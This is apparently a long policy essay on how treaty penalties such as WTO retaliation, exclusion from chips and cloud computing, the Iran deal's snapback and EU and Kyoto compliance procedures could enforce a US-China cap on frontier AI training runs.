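Hathaway and Shapiro identify five choices that negotiators make when they design such a penalty. These allow 32 combinations, of which they found real examples of only eight. The Montreal Protocol and the WTO differ on four of the five:

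| Choice | Montreal Protocol | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Must states impose the penalty? | Yes | No |
| Must a treaty body rule first? | Yes | Yes |
| What do states withhold? | Trade, in response to pollution | Usually trade, in response to trade barriers |
| Must the penalty match the harm? | No | Yes |
| Who imposes it? | All members | Only the state that brought the case |

These limits weaken WTO retaliation. Suppose an illegal tariff is worth $100 million a year to the government that imposes it and costs each of ten trading partners $15 million a year. If one partner brings a case and wins, it may retaliate by only $15 million a year. The penalty also starts only after the ruling, so the violator keeps what it gained during the case. By the enforcement school's reasoning, such a penalty would often be too small to deter.

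The WTO requires a neutral ruling before retaliation and caps the penalty because retaliation can be too attractive. Industries that compete with imports welcome any excuse for a tariff, and governments might invent breaches to please them. Waiting for a ruling also delays retaliation, which can prevent a trade war. In an AI agreement, that delay would be dangerous if the violator needed only months to build a decisive lead.

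### Why Antigua did not punish the United States

Antigua won a WTO case over American restrictions on its internet gambling sites. An arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by suspending its obligations to protect American intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year, a small fraction of what it had requested. In principle, Antiguan companies could then have copied American films or software.

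By 2011 Antigua had not used this right. The United States supplied 58 per cent of its imports, bought almost a quarter of its exports and provided regional security. Antigua had much more to lose from a quarrel, while the penalty would hardly have affected the American economy. Small states can seldom exclude a large one because they usually fail the first and last conditions: the large state does not need what they provide, and they would lose too much by withholding it.

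States can shut out a violator more effectively when they act together. In 1992 the Security Council ordered every member of the United Nations to cut air links and arms sales to Libya until it cooperated over the bombing of two airliners. Libya eventually surrendered suspects for trial, and the Council lifted the sanctions in 2003. Hathaway and Shapiro doubt that sanctions by Britain, Chad and Niger alone would have had much effect. But the United States and China could each veto such an order against itself.

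Size matters less if a small state controls something that others cannot replace. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines from a far larger country, though it would still have to withstand that country's retaliation.

China also has goods to withhold, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced strict new export controls on them, then suspended the controls weeks later as part of a trade truce with the United States. If either country shut the other out, the other could therefore retaliate in kind.

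### What an AI agreement could withhold

An agreement could offer chips, the tools to make them, or cloud computing, which lets a customer rent chips in someone else's data centre. It could also offer access to frontier models over the internet, safety research, and markets for AI products. The table gives rough judgements of how well withholding each benefit would work if the United States and its partners wanted to punish a Chinese breach.

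| Benefit | Valuable to China? | Can suppliers withdraw it? | Do they control it? | Cheap to deny? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Very | New deliveries only | Mostly, despite smuggling | No, chip companies lose sales |
| Chipmaking tools | Very | New machines, spare parts and repairs | Mostly | No, toolmakers lose sales |
| Cloud computing | Very | Yes, almost at once | Partly, since many countries host data centres | Fairly |
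| Frontier models | Somewhat, since China has its own | Yes, unless China has copied them | Partly | Yes |
| Safety research | Somewhat | Not once they have shared it | Hardly, since researchers publish | No, unsafe AI endangers everyone |
| Markets | Very | Yes | Only if many countries take part | No, both sides lose trade |

Cloud computing is the best benefit to withhold from violators because the supplier keeps the chips and could end a customer's access the day after a breach came to light. A buyer of chips would keep the ones it already had. Safety research is the worst benefit to withhold, and withholding it could increase the danger that the treaty was meant to reduce.

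An embargo on new chips would still hurt China, but slowly. If China had as much computing power as its rival when the embargo started, and only the rival's then doubled every year, China would have half as much as its rival after one year and a quarter after two. That would be a heavy penalty in a long race but might come too late in a short one.

### Who controls these goods in late 2026

The United States broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. It has since loosened some of these limits and tightened others, most recently in November 2026. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019.

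Some chips are smuggled past these controls. On 3 December Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang was describing smuggling into China and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. It was the first time Huang had acknowledged such smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

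The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained about remote access, citing reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee is still investigating. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that it authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

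Smuggling weakens exclusion as a penalty because a violator would lose only the difference between what it could buy openly and what it could still obtain in secret. This difference might be large for a country that needed a million chips, but it would matter much less for a hidden project that needed 10,000.

In November the United States and several partners agreed to jointly protect the supply chain. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that nine governments took part. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists ten: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, only Singapore is missing from the Financial Times list as reproduced in InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду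 про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

The declaration defines which technologies need protection and creates five working groups. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no trade bans and creates no treaty-like obligations. The first signatories also did not include two of the most important suppliers, Taiwan (home of TSMC) and the Netherlands. The Netherlands was due to sign later with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

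The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) describes a planned "Pax Pass" platform to help members move valuable AI goods across borders. The group could withdraw this benefit, much like access to trade under the Montreal Protocol. The threat of losing it might work better on the partners than on China, since the group could remove a member that let restricted chips through.

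*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. The complaint is self-interested, but it points to a real difference from outcasting, which Hathaway and Shapiro describe as using penalties that end when the violator complies again. A supply pact that excludes China no matter what China does gives it no reason to keep any rule.

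China is trying to depend less on foreign technology. Pony.ai, a Chinese driverless-car company, uses Chinese processors for part of its AI training, although EconoTimes reports that their cost-effectiveness is not yet ideal. InternetUA cites analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence who think China could lead the world in large language models by 2030 despite the export restrictions. As its own chips and models improve, a threat to withhold foreign ones will deter it less.

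Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission. A treaty could not take a model away from a violator that already had a copy.

### Nothing left to take away

The biggest obstacle to using exclusion against China is that the United States already withholds much of what it could threaten to withdraw. Hathaway and Shapiro describe the same problem with Burma, which was so isolated by 2011 that other countries had few benefits left to deny it. North Korea was in a similar position in June 1994. The IAEA suspended technical assistance to the country, which withdrew from the agency within days.

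A deal with China might therefore have to grant access first, so that China would have something to lose. The earlier calculation of when cheating pays can show how much this might help. Complying was worth 60, a decisive lead was worth 200, and a violator that failed to gain one faced permanent punishment worth 19. Suppose that the treaty also gives each complying state goods worth 1 a year, and that a violator loses them from the following year. If q is the chance of a decisive lead, cheating pays when

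5 + 1 + 200q + 19(1 − q) > 60 + 20

This is true once q passes about 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the goods. If a decisive lead is worth 1,000, the goods raise the threshold only from about 4 to 6 per cent.

The goods deter cheating only if China expects to keep them by complying. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance each year that Washington will cut it off anyway, perhaps over Taiwan or because a new president wants to look tough. The threshold for a prize of 200 then falls from 30 to about 23 per cent, and most of the deterrent effect disappears. The United States tightened its chip rules in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so Chinese officials have reason to doubt that complying would protect their access.

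China might also refuse to become dependent. In July 2025 Lutnick argued for selling China enough chips to keep its developers reliant on American technology. Two months later Chinese regulators reportedly told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. A government that expects a rival to exploit its dependence will want to avoid becoming dependent, even if it has to accept worse chips for a while.

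### The security objection

Critics of selling chips to China worry more about what China would do with the chips than about whether it would keep a treaty. Scott told the hearing that "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States. The objection also follows from the case for racing. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe that view, a state should try to slow its competitors' frontier AI as well as speed up its own.

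Chips sold as a reward for compliance could make the treaty less stable, because China would keep them after a breach and they could help it win. Suppose China would have a 15 per cent chance of a decisive lead if it cheated without the chips. It should comply, because cheating is worthwhile only above a threshold of 20 per cent. The promised goods raise that threshold to 30 per cent, but if the chips China had already received raised its chance of a decisive lead to 35 per cent, it should cheat.

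This argument is strong against large sales of chips and even stronger against sales of chipmaking tools, which a country could use to make chips for years. It is weaker against benefits that the supplier continues to control. Supporters of a deal could also reply that some chips already get past export controls, and that denying China chips encourages it to develop its own.

Denial has security risks too. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941 in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan decided to seize oil in Southeast Asia instead, and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor that December to keep it from interfering. Excluding a powerful state from something it considers vital can lead it to use force. In the case of AI, that force could be directed at Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made.

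Negotiators could try to reduce the risk by requiring chips that stop working unless the supplier renews a licence. China would probably object. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

Renting China computing power in a third country would avoid most of these problems. China would never possess the chips, the host could monitor how much computing each customer used, and the supplier could cut off access quickly. But China would have to trust the host with its data, and it could keep any model it had trained there even after losing access. The United States would also have to reverse its policy, because Scott called remote access unacceptable and the November rules restricted it.

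## Sanctions that return automatically: the Iran nuclear deal

Shutting a violator out of benefits usually takes a new decision, which its allies may block. When six powers and the European Union negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, they made that decision in advance. They lifted the United Nations' sanctions on Iran but added a "snapback" rule that would restore them automatically unless the Security Council agreed to keep them suspended.

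### Limits in return for relief

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), mainly concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of the metal that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of it, fuel for most power stations 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually about 90 per cent. The text, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), includes these limits:

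- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of this uranium, also for 15 years.
- For 10 years it would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.
- It would stop enriching at Fordow, an underground site, for 15 years.
- It would give inspectors from the IAEA a long-term presence, and let them monitor its uranium ore for 25 years.

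In January 2016, after the IAEA had verified the first cuts to Iran's nuclear program, the Security Council, the European Union and the United States lifted sanctions on Iran's oil, banks, shipping and much else. American officials estimated that the deal's limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

### A veto turned around

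Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal, together with paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution, set out how the sanctions could return:

1. A party complains to a commission of all the parties, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have another 15 days. The board's opinion does not bind anyone.
3. If the board has given an opinion, the commission considers it for up to 5 days.
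4. A complaining party that is still dissatisfied, and considers the breach significant, may stop keeping its own commitments "in whole or in part", notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must.
6. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

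The full procedure takes 65 days. The parties can extend the early stages by consensus, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) points out that the deal does not limit how many times they can do so. The complaining party can also stop the sanctions from returning by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue.

An ordinary sanctions resolution needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so Russia or China could have blocked one against Iran. Resolution 2231 instead required nine votes and no veto to continue sanctions relief. The United States, Britain or France could therefore bring the sanctions back alone, by giving notice and then vetoing the resolution to continue relief. Germany could also give notice, but it had no veto, so the sanctions would have returned only if a permanent member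 vetoed the resolution or fewer than nine members supported it.

### From the American exit to the return of sanctions

The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits when President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. He restored American sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Most large European companies left, so Iran lost much of its sanctions relief even though the other parties had stayed in the deal. Iran could complain to the commission, but the last step of that procedure would only have restored more sanctions on Iran.

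Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in stages, as the IAEA's reports record:

| Date | What the IAEA reported |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The stockpile passed 300 kg, and enrichment reached about 4.5 per cent |
| November 2019 | Enrichment resumed at Fordow |
| January 2021 | Enrichment reached 20 per cent |
| April 2021 | Enrichment reached 60 per cent |
| February 2024 | Iran had about 121 kg enriched to 60 per cent |
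| May 2025 | It had about 409 kg |
| June 2025 | It had about 441 kg |

By the IAEA's measure, the last amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran called its steps a lawful response to the American exit, since the deal let a party with an unresolved complaint stop meeting its commitments. Britain, France and Germany disagreed and complained to the commission in January 2020. Within three weeks, the parties extended the discussion indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

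That August the Trump administration tried to trigger the snapback. It argued that Resolution 2231 listed the United States as a participant, and that leaving the deal had not changed the list. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members replied that a state that had left could not use the procedure, and the Council never held the vote. The United States declared in September 2020 that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government applied them, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in 2021. Talks to revive the deal then failed.

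In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August. They offered to delay the snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four Council members voted to continue the relief, so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

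### Sanctions that two permanent members reject

The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that Russia and China do not recognise the measures because they deny that the Europeans had the right to trigger the snapback, and hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that all the sanctions ended with it.

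Russia and China have since used the Council's ordinary rules to hinder enforcement. In September 2026, the committee that is supposed to oversee the sanctions still had no chair and no panel of experts to help it, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The dispute also delayed the appointment of chairs to the Council's other committees for a record eight months. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it. The United States accuses Russia of breaking the arms ban, including by supplying attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA.

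The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back either. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, after the strikes. It agreed to new inspection terms that September but abandoned them after the sanctions returned. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and Iran struck back across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April. In June, American officials described terms under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Such a waiver works like a snapback controlled by one government, because the United States can restore the sanctions by not renewing the waiver.

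That month the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). By mid-November inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first strikes. Its figure of 441 kilograms dates from June 2025, and it cannot say where the uranium is now.

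Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat, and a government spokesman blamed the attacks for the breakdown (Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) described talks to avert another round of fighting.

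The strikes make it hard to judge what the snapback achieved. Iran had shut the inspectors out before the Europeans triggered it, and the strikes had already damaged the nuclear programme far more than an arms embargo could.

### Weaknesses in the design

The automatic mechanism worked, and its value became clear a year later, when the same governments tried the ordinary route. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China opposed. The Arms Control Association (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026) considers action there unlikely because either country could veto it.

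But the reversed vote covered only the sanctions themselves. The expert panel needed a new mandate each year, and Russia and China could still veto each renewal. Negotiators could have avoided this by giving the panel a mandate that lasted as long as the sanctions. Even then, they had no way to make Russia or China apply the sanctions, and China buys most of Iran's oil, a trade the restored UN measures do not ban.

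The penalty was also all-or-nothing. The Council could not restore only some of the sanctions when Iran enriched uranium to 4.5 per cent instead of the permitted 3.67. Iran had warned in the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so the Europeans would have given up all the remaining limits to punish a small breach. Paragraph 36 did allow a milder response, because a complaining party could suspend some of its own commitments. The Europeans could have restored a few of their own sanctions in 2019, but they were trying to persuade Iran to stay in the deal after the United States had taken away most of its benefits.

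The snapback power was also due to expire in October 2025, although the enrichment cap it protected ran until January 2031. The Europeans gave notice that they would use it 51 days before it expired. Iran's breaches had been growing for six years by then, so the approaching deadline probably influenced the Europeans' timing as much as Iran's latest conduct did.

The most serious gap was that the deal set a penalty for Iran if it broke the terms but none for the United States if it left. Nothing would restore the trade Iran lost after a US withdrawal, and Iran could respond only by dropping the limits on its nuclear program. That response frightened the Europeans, who had kept their promises, as much as it frightened the Americans.

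### Did the threat deter Iran?

President Obama said in 2015 that the snapback would ensure Iran could not cheat and keep its sanctions relief. Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former secretaries of state, doubted that governments would restore sanctions promptly once their companies were doing business in Iran. Robert Satloff, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, compared the deal to a legal system that punishes every crime with death, so that courts let lesser offenders go.

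Iran's conduct partly supports each side. It kept to the main limits for more than three years, including a year after the American exit, as a defender of the snapback would expect. It then exceeded one limit after another for six years while the Europeans did not use the snapback, much as Satloff had predicted. Iran was also deterring the Europeans by warning that it might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they restored the sanctions.

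An example with invented numbers suggests why the threat weakened. Suppose the relief was worth 10 to Iran, 8 of which depended on the United States, and exceeding the limits was worth 5. While the deal was intact, the threat of losing 10 would deter a breach. After the United States left, the Europeans could threaten to withdraw only the remaining 2. This explanation fits the timing of Iran's breaches better than the view that the snapback never mattered. It does not prove that the snapback deterred Iran, because a government satisfied with the deal would have behaved the same way until 2018.

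### A snapback for AI

A snapback can restore only measures that already exist. The United States has export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and China has the rare earth controls that it suspended in 2025. An agreement could suspend both sets of controls as long as the parties complied with a cap on AI training.

The reversed vote would add little to an agreement between only the United States and China, because each can restore its own export controls without anyone's permission. It would matter more for other suppliers, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could agree in advance that their controls would return together unless all of them voted to continue the relief. A supplier that disputed the breach might still refuse to apply its controls, as Russia and China have refused to apply the restored sanctions on Iran.

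The Security Council could use the same rule against a third country with a hidden AI programme. China, unlike Iran, has a veto on the Council, so using the rule against China would require it to vote beforehand for sanctions on itself that it could not later block.

Under the Iran deal, the complaining party alone decided whether a breach was serious enough to bring back sanctions. In an AI agreement, the same rule would let either side end the deal over an honest disagreement about its terms, such as whether synthetic data counts toward a cap. A technical body could rule on the dispute first, but each extra step takes time.

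Thirty days suited a deal under which Iran's breakout time was about a year. By July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks, far shorter than the procedure, although Iran would have needed longer to build a usable weapon. Breakout time could also shrink under an AI agreement. In Gan's model of a pause, a secret project begun after two years would overtake the leader in 5.7 months, or about 173 days. The full 65-day procedure would leave 108 days for the other side to detect the project and for the penalty to take effect. An embargo on new chips might take a year or more to do serious damage, so it would be too slow even if the notice period were cut to a week.

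Negotiators could instead suspend the relief on the day of the complaint and restore it if the accused state clears itself. This would be the better choice whenever

p × w > (1 − p) × s

Here p is the chance that the complaint is right, w is the daily harm from leaving a real breach unanswered, and s is the daily harm from a mistaken suspension. If w is four times s, the parties should suspend first whenever the complaint has more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. Suspending first would make sense for rented computing, which a supplier can switch off and on again, but less sense for a factory that depends on regular deliveries of spare parts.

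### Releasing both sides

A two-way snapback would also lift the complaining state's limits. If the United States reported a breach and China could not resolve it in time, American laboratories could exceed the cap too. The same clause would release China if the United States broke its promises or withdrew the relief, which would fill the gap Iran faced in 2018. A written clause could avoid the three months' notice that the law of treaties usually requires, and both governments would know what to expect.

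A state that wants to race could make a false complaint. Under the shallow treaty in the earlier examples, if a complaint released only the state that made it, a false one could raise that state's yearly payoff from 3 to 5 until the other state responded. If a complaint released both states, the complaining state's payoff would fall to 1. The clause should therefore release both sides at the same moment and forbid new training runs above the cap until then. A state might still make a false complaint if it expected to win an open race or had quietly prepared for one. Like any threat to resume training, the release would deter a rival only if the rival expected the other side to use it.

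A limited release would be safer than ending the cap altogether. If one state did a run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations by its rival's count, the rival could do one run of the same size, and the cap would then apply to both again. Because the treaty allowed the second run, the first state would have less reason to treat it as a new provocation.

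## Designs that combine help with penalties

The Iran deal had one heavy penalty and no milder one that the Europeans were willing to use. The European Union (EU), by contrast, responds to breaches by its own members with many small steps. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) calls these steps a "management-enforcement ladder" and uses the EU's record to argue that managerial and enforcement methods work best together.

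### How the European Union ends breaches

EU governments most often break EU rules by failing to put a directive into national law on time. The European Commission, which supervises them, starts by helping them comply. It pays poorer regions to adjust, gives new members extra time and publishes guidance on unclear rules. It checks compliance itself but learns of most suspected breaches from complaints by citizens and companies. Informal talks with the government then clear up most misunderstandings.

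If the Commission still suspects a breach, it sends a formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" that sets out its legal case, and finally takes the government to the European Court of Justice. The Commission wins about 90 per cent of the judgments. Since 1993 the court has been able to fine a government that ignores a judgment. The Commission proposes daily fines large enough to cancel what the state gains from the breach, as the enforcement school would advise.

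Few cases get that far. Tallberg reports where the 1,900 cases closed in 1999 ended:

| Where the case ended | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before a formal notice | 763 | 40.2% |
| Before a reasoned opinion | 593 | 31.2% |
| Before referral to the court | 435 | 22.9% |
| Before the court's judgment | 40 | 2.1% |
| After the judgment | 69 | 3.6% |

Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to twelve members. About 38 per cent of these cases reached a reasoned opinion and 11 per cent reached the court. The Commission proposed fines in 21 cases from 1997 to 2000, and the court imposed only one, on Greece over a waste dump in Crete.

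These figures cannot show whether governments complied because the Commission helped them or because they feared the court. The history of the fines is better evidence. Governments ignored a growing number of the court's judgments until it gained the power to fine them. The backlog then shrank, and France settled a case it had lost eleven years earlier.

But some breaches needed a different remedy. Finland faced 290 proceedings in 1996, largely because the self-governing Åland Islands had to pass their own versions of many EU laws. After Finland dealt with this, the number fell to 44 in 1999.

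A later study, *Law and Order in the European Union*, finds that neither school explains why some members break EU law more often than others. Its explanation is how much freedom governments have from their parliaments. This challenges both schools' accounts of what causes breaches, but not Tallberg's finding that the ladder usually ends them.

The ladder would be hard to copy. Governments dislike accusing one another, so the EU relies on an independent prosecutor, which opened over 800 cases a year, compared with about 30 at the WTO. Tallberg doubts that most governments would give up that much control. The ladder is also slow. Tallberg concludes that breaches in the EU are fairly common but seldom last. That is good enough for product standards, but a country that breached an AI treaty even temporarily might have time to win the AI race.

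### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol also combined help with penalties, through a committee with two branches. Under the UN climate convention's (UNFCCC) draft rules, *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the facilitative branch would advise struggling countries and warn them early that they might miss their targets. The enforcement branch would judge whether a developed country had exceeded its emissions limit.

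Under the final rules that the UNFCCC published, a country would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for each tonne it emitted over its limit. It would also have to submit a plan for meeting its next target, and could not sell emission allowances in the meantime.

This penalty came late. The limit covered total emissions from 2008 to 2012, so the branch had to wait for experts to review the last year's emissions, and then another 100 days while countries could still buy spare allowances. Its own procedure could take about 35 more weeks, not counting any appeal. The penalty also reduced an allowance that the country had yet to negotiate, so a government that expected to be penalized could hold out for a looser target.

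Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level (Toronto Star, *Hitting Bottom*, 2011). In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the protocol, which he said would save about $14 billion in penalties (China Daily, 2011). The protocol's rules contained no fine, however, and Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) gives a similar figure, $13.6 billion, as Kent's estimate of the cost of meeting the target.

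Canada gave notice of its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect exactly a year later (United Nations, *Canada*, 2011). That was 16 days before the commitment period ended, so the enforcement branch could not apply the penalty for missing the target. Advice would hardly have helped either, since Kent said his government had made clear since 2006 that it would not implement the protocol (Maclean's, *Canada out of Kyoto*). He also complained that Kyoto did not bind the United States or China (IISD, 2011).

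As Canada's exit shows, a violator can leave a treaty instead of accepting the penalty, so it never has to lose more than it would by leaving. Suppose a state would gain 5 from a breach, lose 8 from the penalty and lose 3 by leaving. It will commit the breach, leave and come out 2 ahead. Raising the penalty to 80 would change nothing, but raising the loss from leaving above 5 would deter the breach.

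EU fines work partly because leaving the EU means losing easy access to its market. Canada lost nothing comparable by leaving the Kyoto Protocol. An AI agreement could discourage withdrawal by cutting off benefits, such as rented computing, to countries that leave, or slow withdrawal by requiring long notice.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. Large data centres have been built in as little as four months, and Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that starts building one. But a violator could also withdraw before facing any penalty that took more than four months to impose. A procedure like Kyoto's would be too slow to prevent this, while the 65-day snapback in the Iran deal would be fast enough.

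### What AI proposals do after a suspected breach

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A state accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

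If the explanation is unsatisfactory, an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, takes up the case. It can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", a last resort that includes cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

The draft therefore begins with managerial steps and ends with enforcement, like the EU's ladder, but the inspection step in between is weak. Inspecting a suspected site requires the Council's consensus, so either superpower could block an inspection of itself. Yet any party with "credible evidence" may use force first and have the Council review it afterwards. A dispute between the two superpowers could thus go from an unsatisfactory letter to sanctions, and then to air strikes, without an inspection. The parties also promise not to treat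 a justified strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power would find that promise hard to keep after an attack on its data centres.

Scher and colleagues would restrict withdrawal more than Kyoto's drafters did. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice, remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and remain subject to Protective Actions. But a state strong enough to defy the treaty might also refuse to remove or disable its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

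*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It relies on enforcement, mainly against companies. Independent national regulators would license large training runs, and could stop a run, revoke a licence, prosecute staff or dissolve the company. The institutions meant to make governments comply come in a later phase.

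A published critique casts doubt on whether this would work in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and local officials often protect successful firms. When the central government tried to reduce smog after 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until it sent its own inspectors. The critique suggests that an international body could offer local officials training and equipment, which would also let the body see what they were doing. It also recommends incentives for governments from the start, because China will have less to lose by defecting once it can make its own advanced chips.

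Proposals for a framework convention, which would start with general duties as the ozone treaties did, are closer to the managerial school. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The convention has no duties tied to what general-purpose models can do. Parties that disagree about it must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means, but there is no penalty for refusing. This approach would suit a promise to share testing methods better than a cap on training.

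At the other extreme, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance could start with covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and escalate as far as bombing its data centres. The proposal applies the enforcement school's logic without a treaty, so a state cannot escape the penalty by withdrawing from one. But the attacker does not have to ask for an explanation first, and it may be wrong about what the rival is building.

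*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a way to prevent breaches instead of punishing them. States would deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built to refuse any order that would violate a chosen treaty. The article also argues that the law should attribute an agent's acts to the state that deployed it, so that a government could not blame a breach on its software.

The idea resembles the separate ballast tanks on oil tankers and fits the managerial school best because it builds compliance into routine work. It would not settle a dispute over what the treaty means, so the article considers special bodies to interpret it. Other states would also have to verify that a government was not using a second set of agents without the restriction.

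### One unreported training run, three causes

Suppose a treaty between the United States and China bans training runs above 10^26 operations unless the developer's government reports the run and the other government agrees to it. Chinese analysts conclude that an American laboratory has trained a model with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the US government has not reported the run.

The two governments may count differently, as in the earlier example, where the American total was only 8.5 × 10^25. China should ask for the laboratory's records, and a technical body should decide how to count future runs. If an American laboratory then ignored the ruling, China could fairly call it evasion and begin to withhold benefits. But a disagreement about definitions could destroy the treaty if China assumed bad faith at once and answered with a large run of its own.

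Alternatively, the laboratory may have lied to Washington. China should then share its evidence privately, so that the company isn't warned and can't hide copies of the model. American officials could secure the model, prosecute the managers and let inspectors confirm what they found. If Washington has done nothing after, say, two weeks, China should start withholding benefits, because the US government would then be tolerating the breach. Punishing Washington immediately would antagonise the only authority that can search the laboratory. Treating the case as a dispute over counting wouldn't help either, because the technical body would be working from the company's false figures.

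Such cases may become more common as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of compute at which a control stops working.

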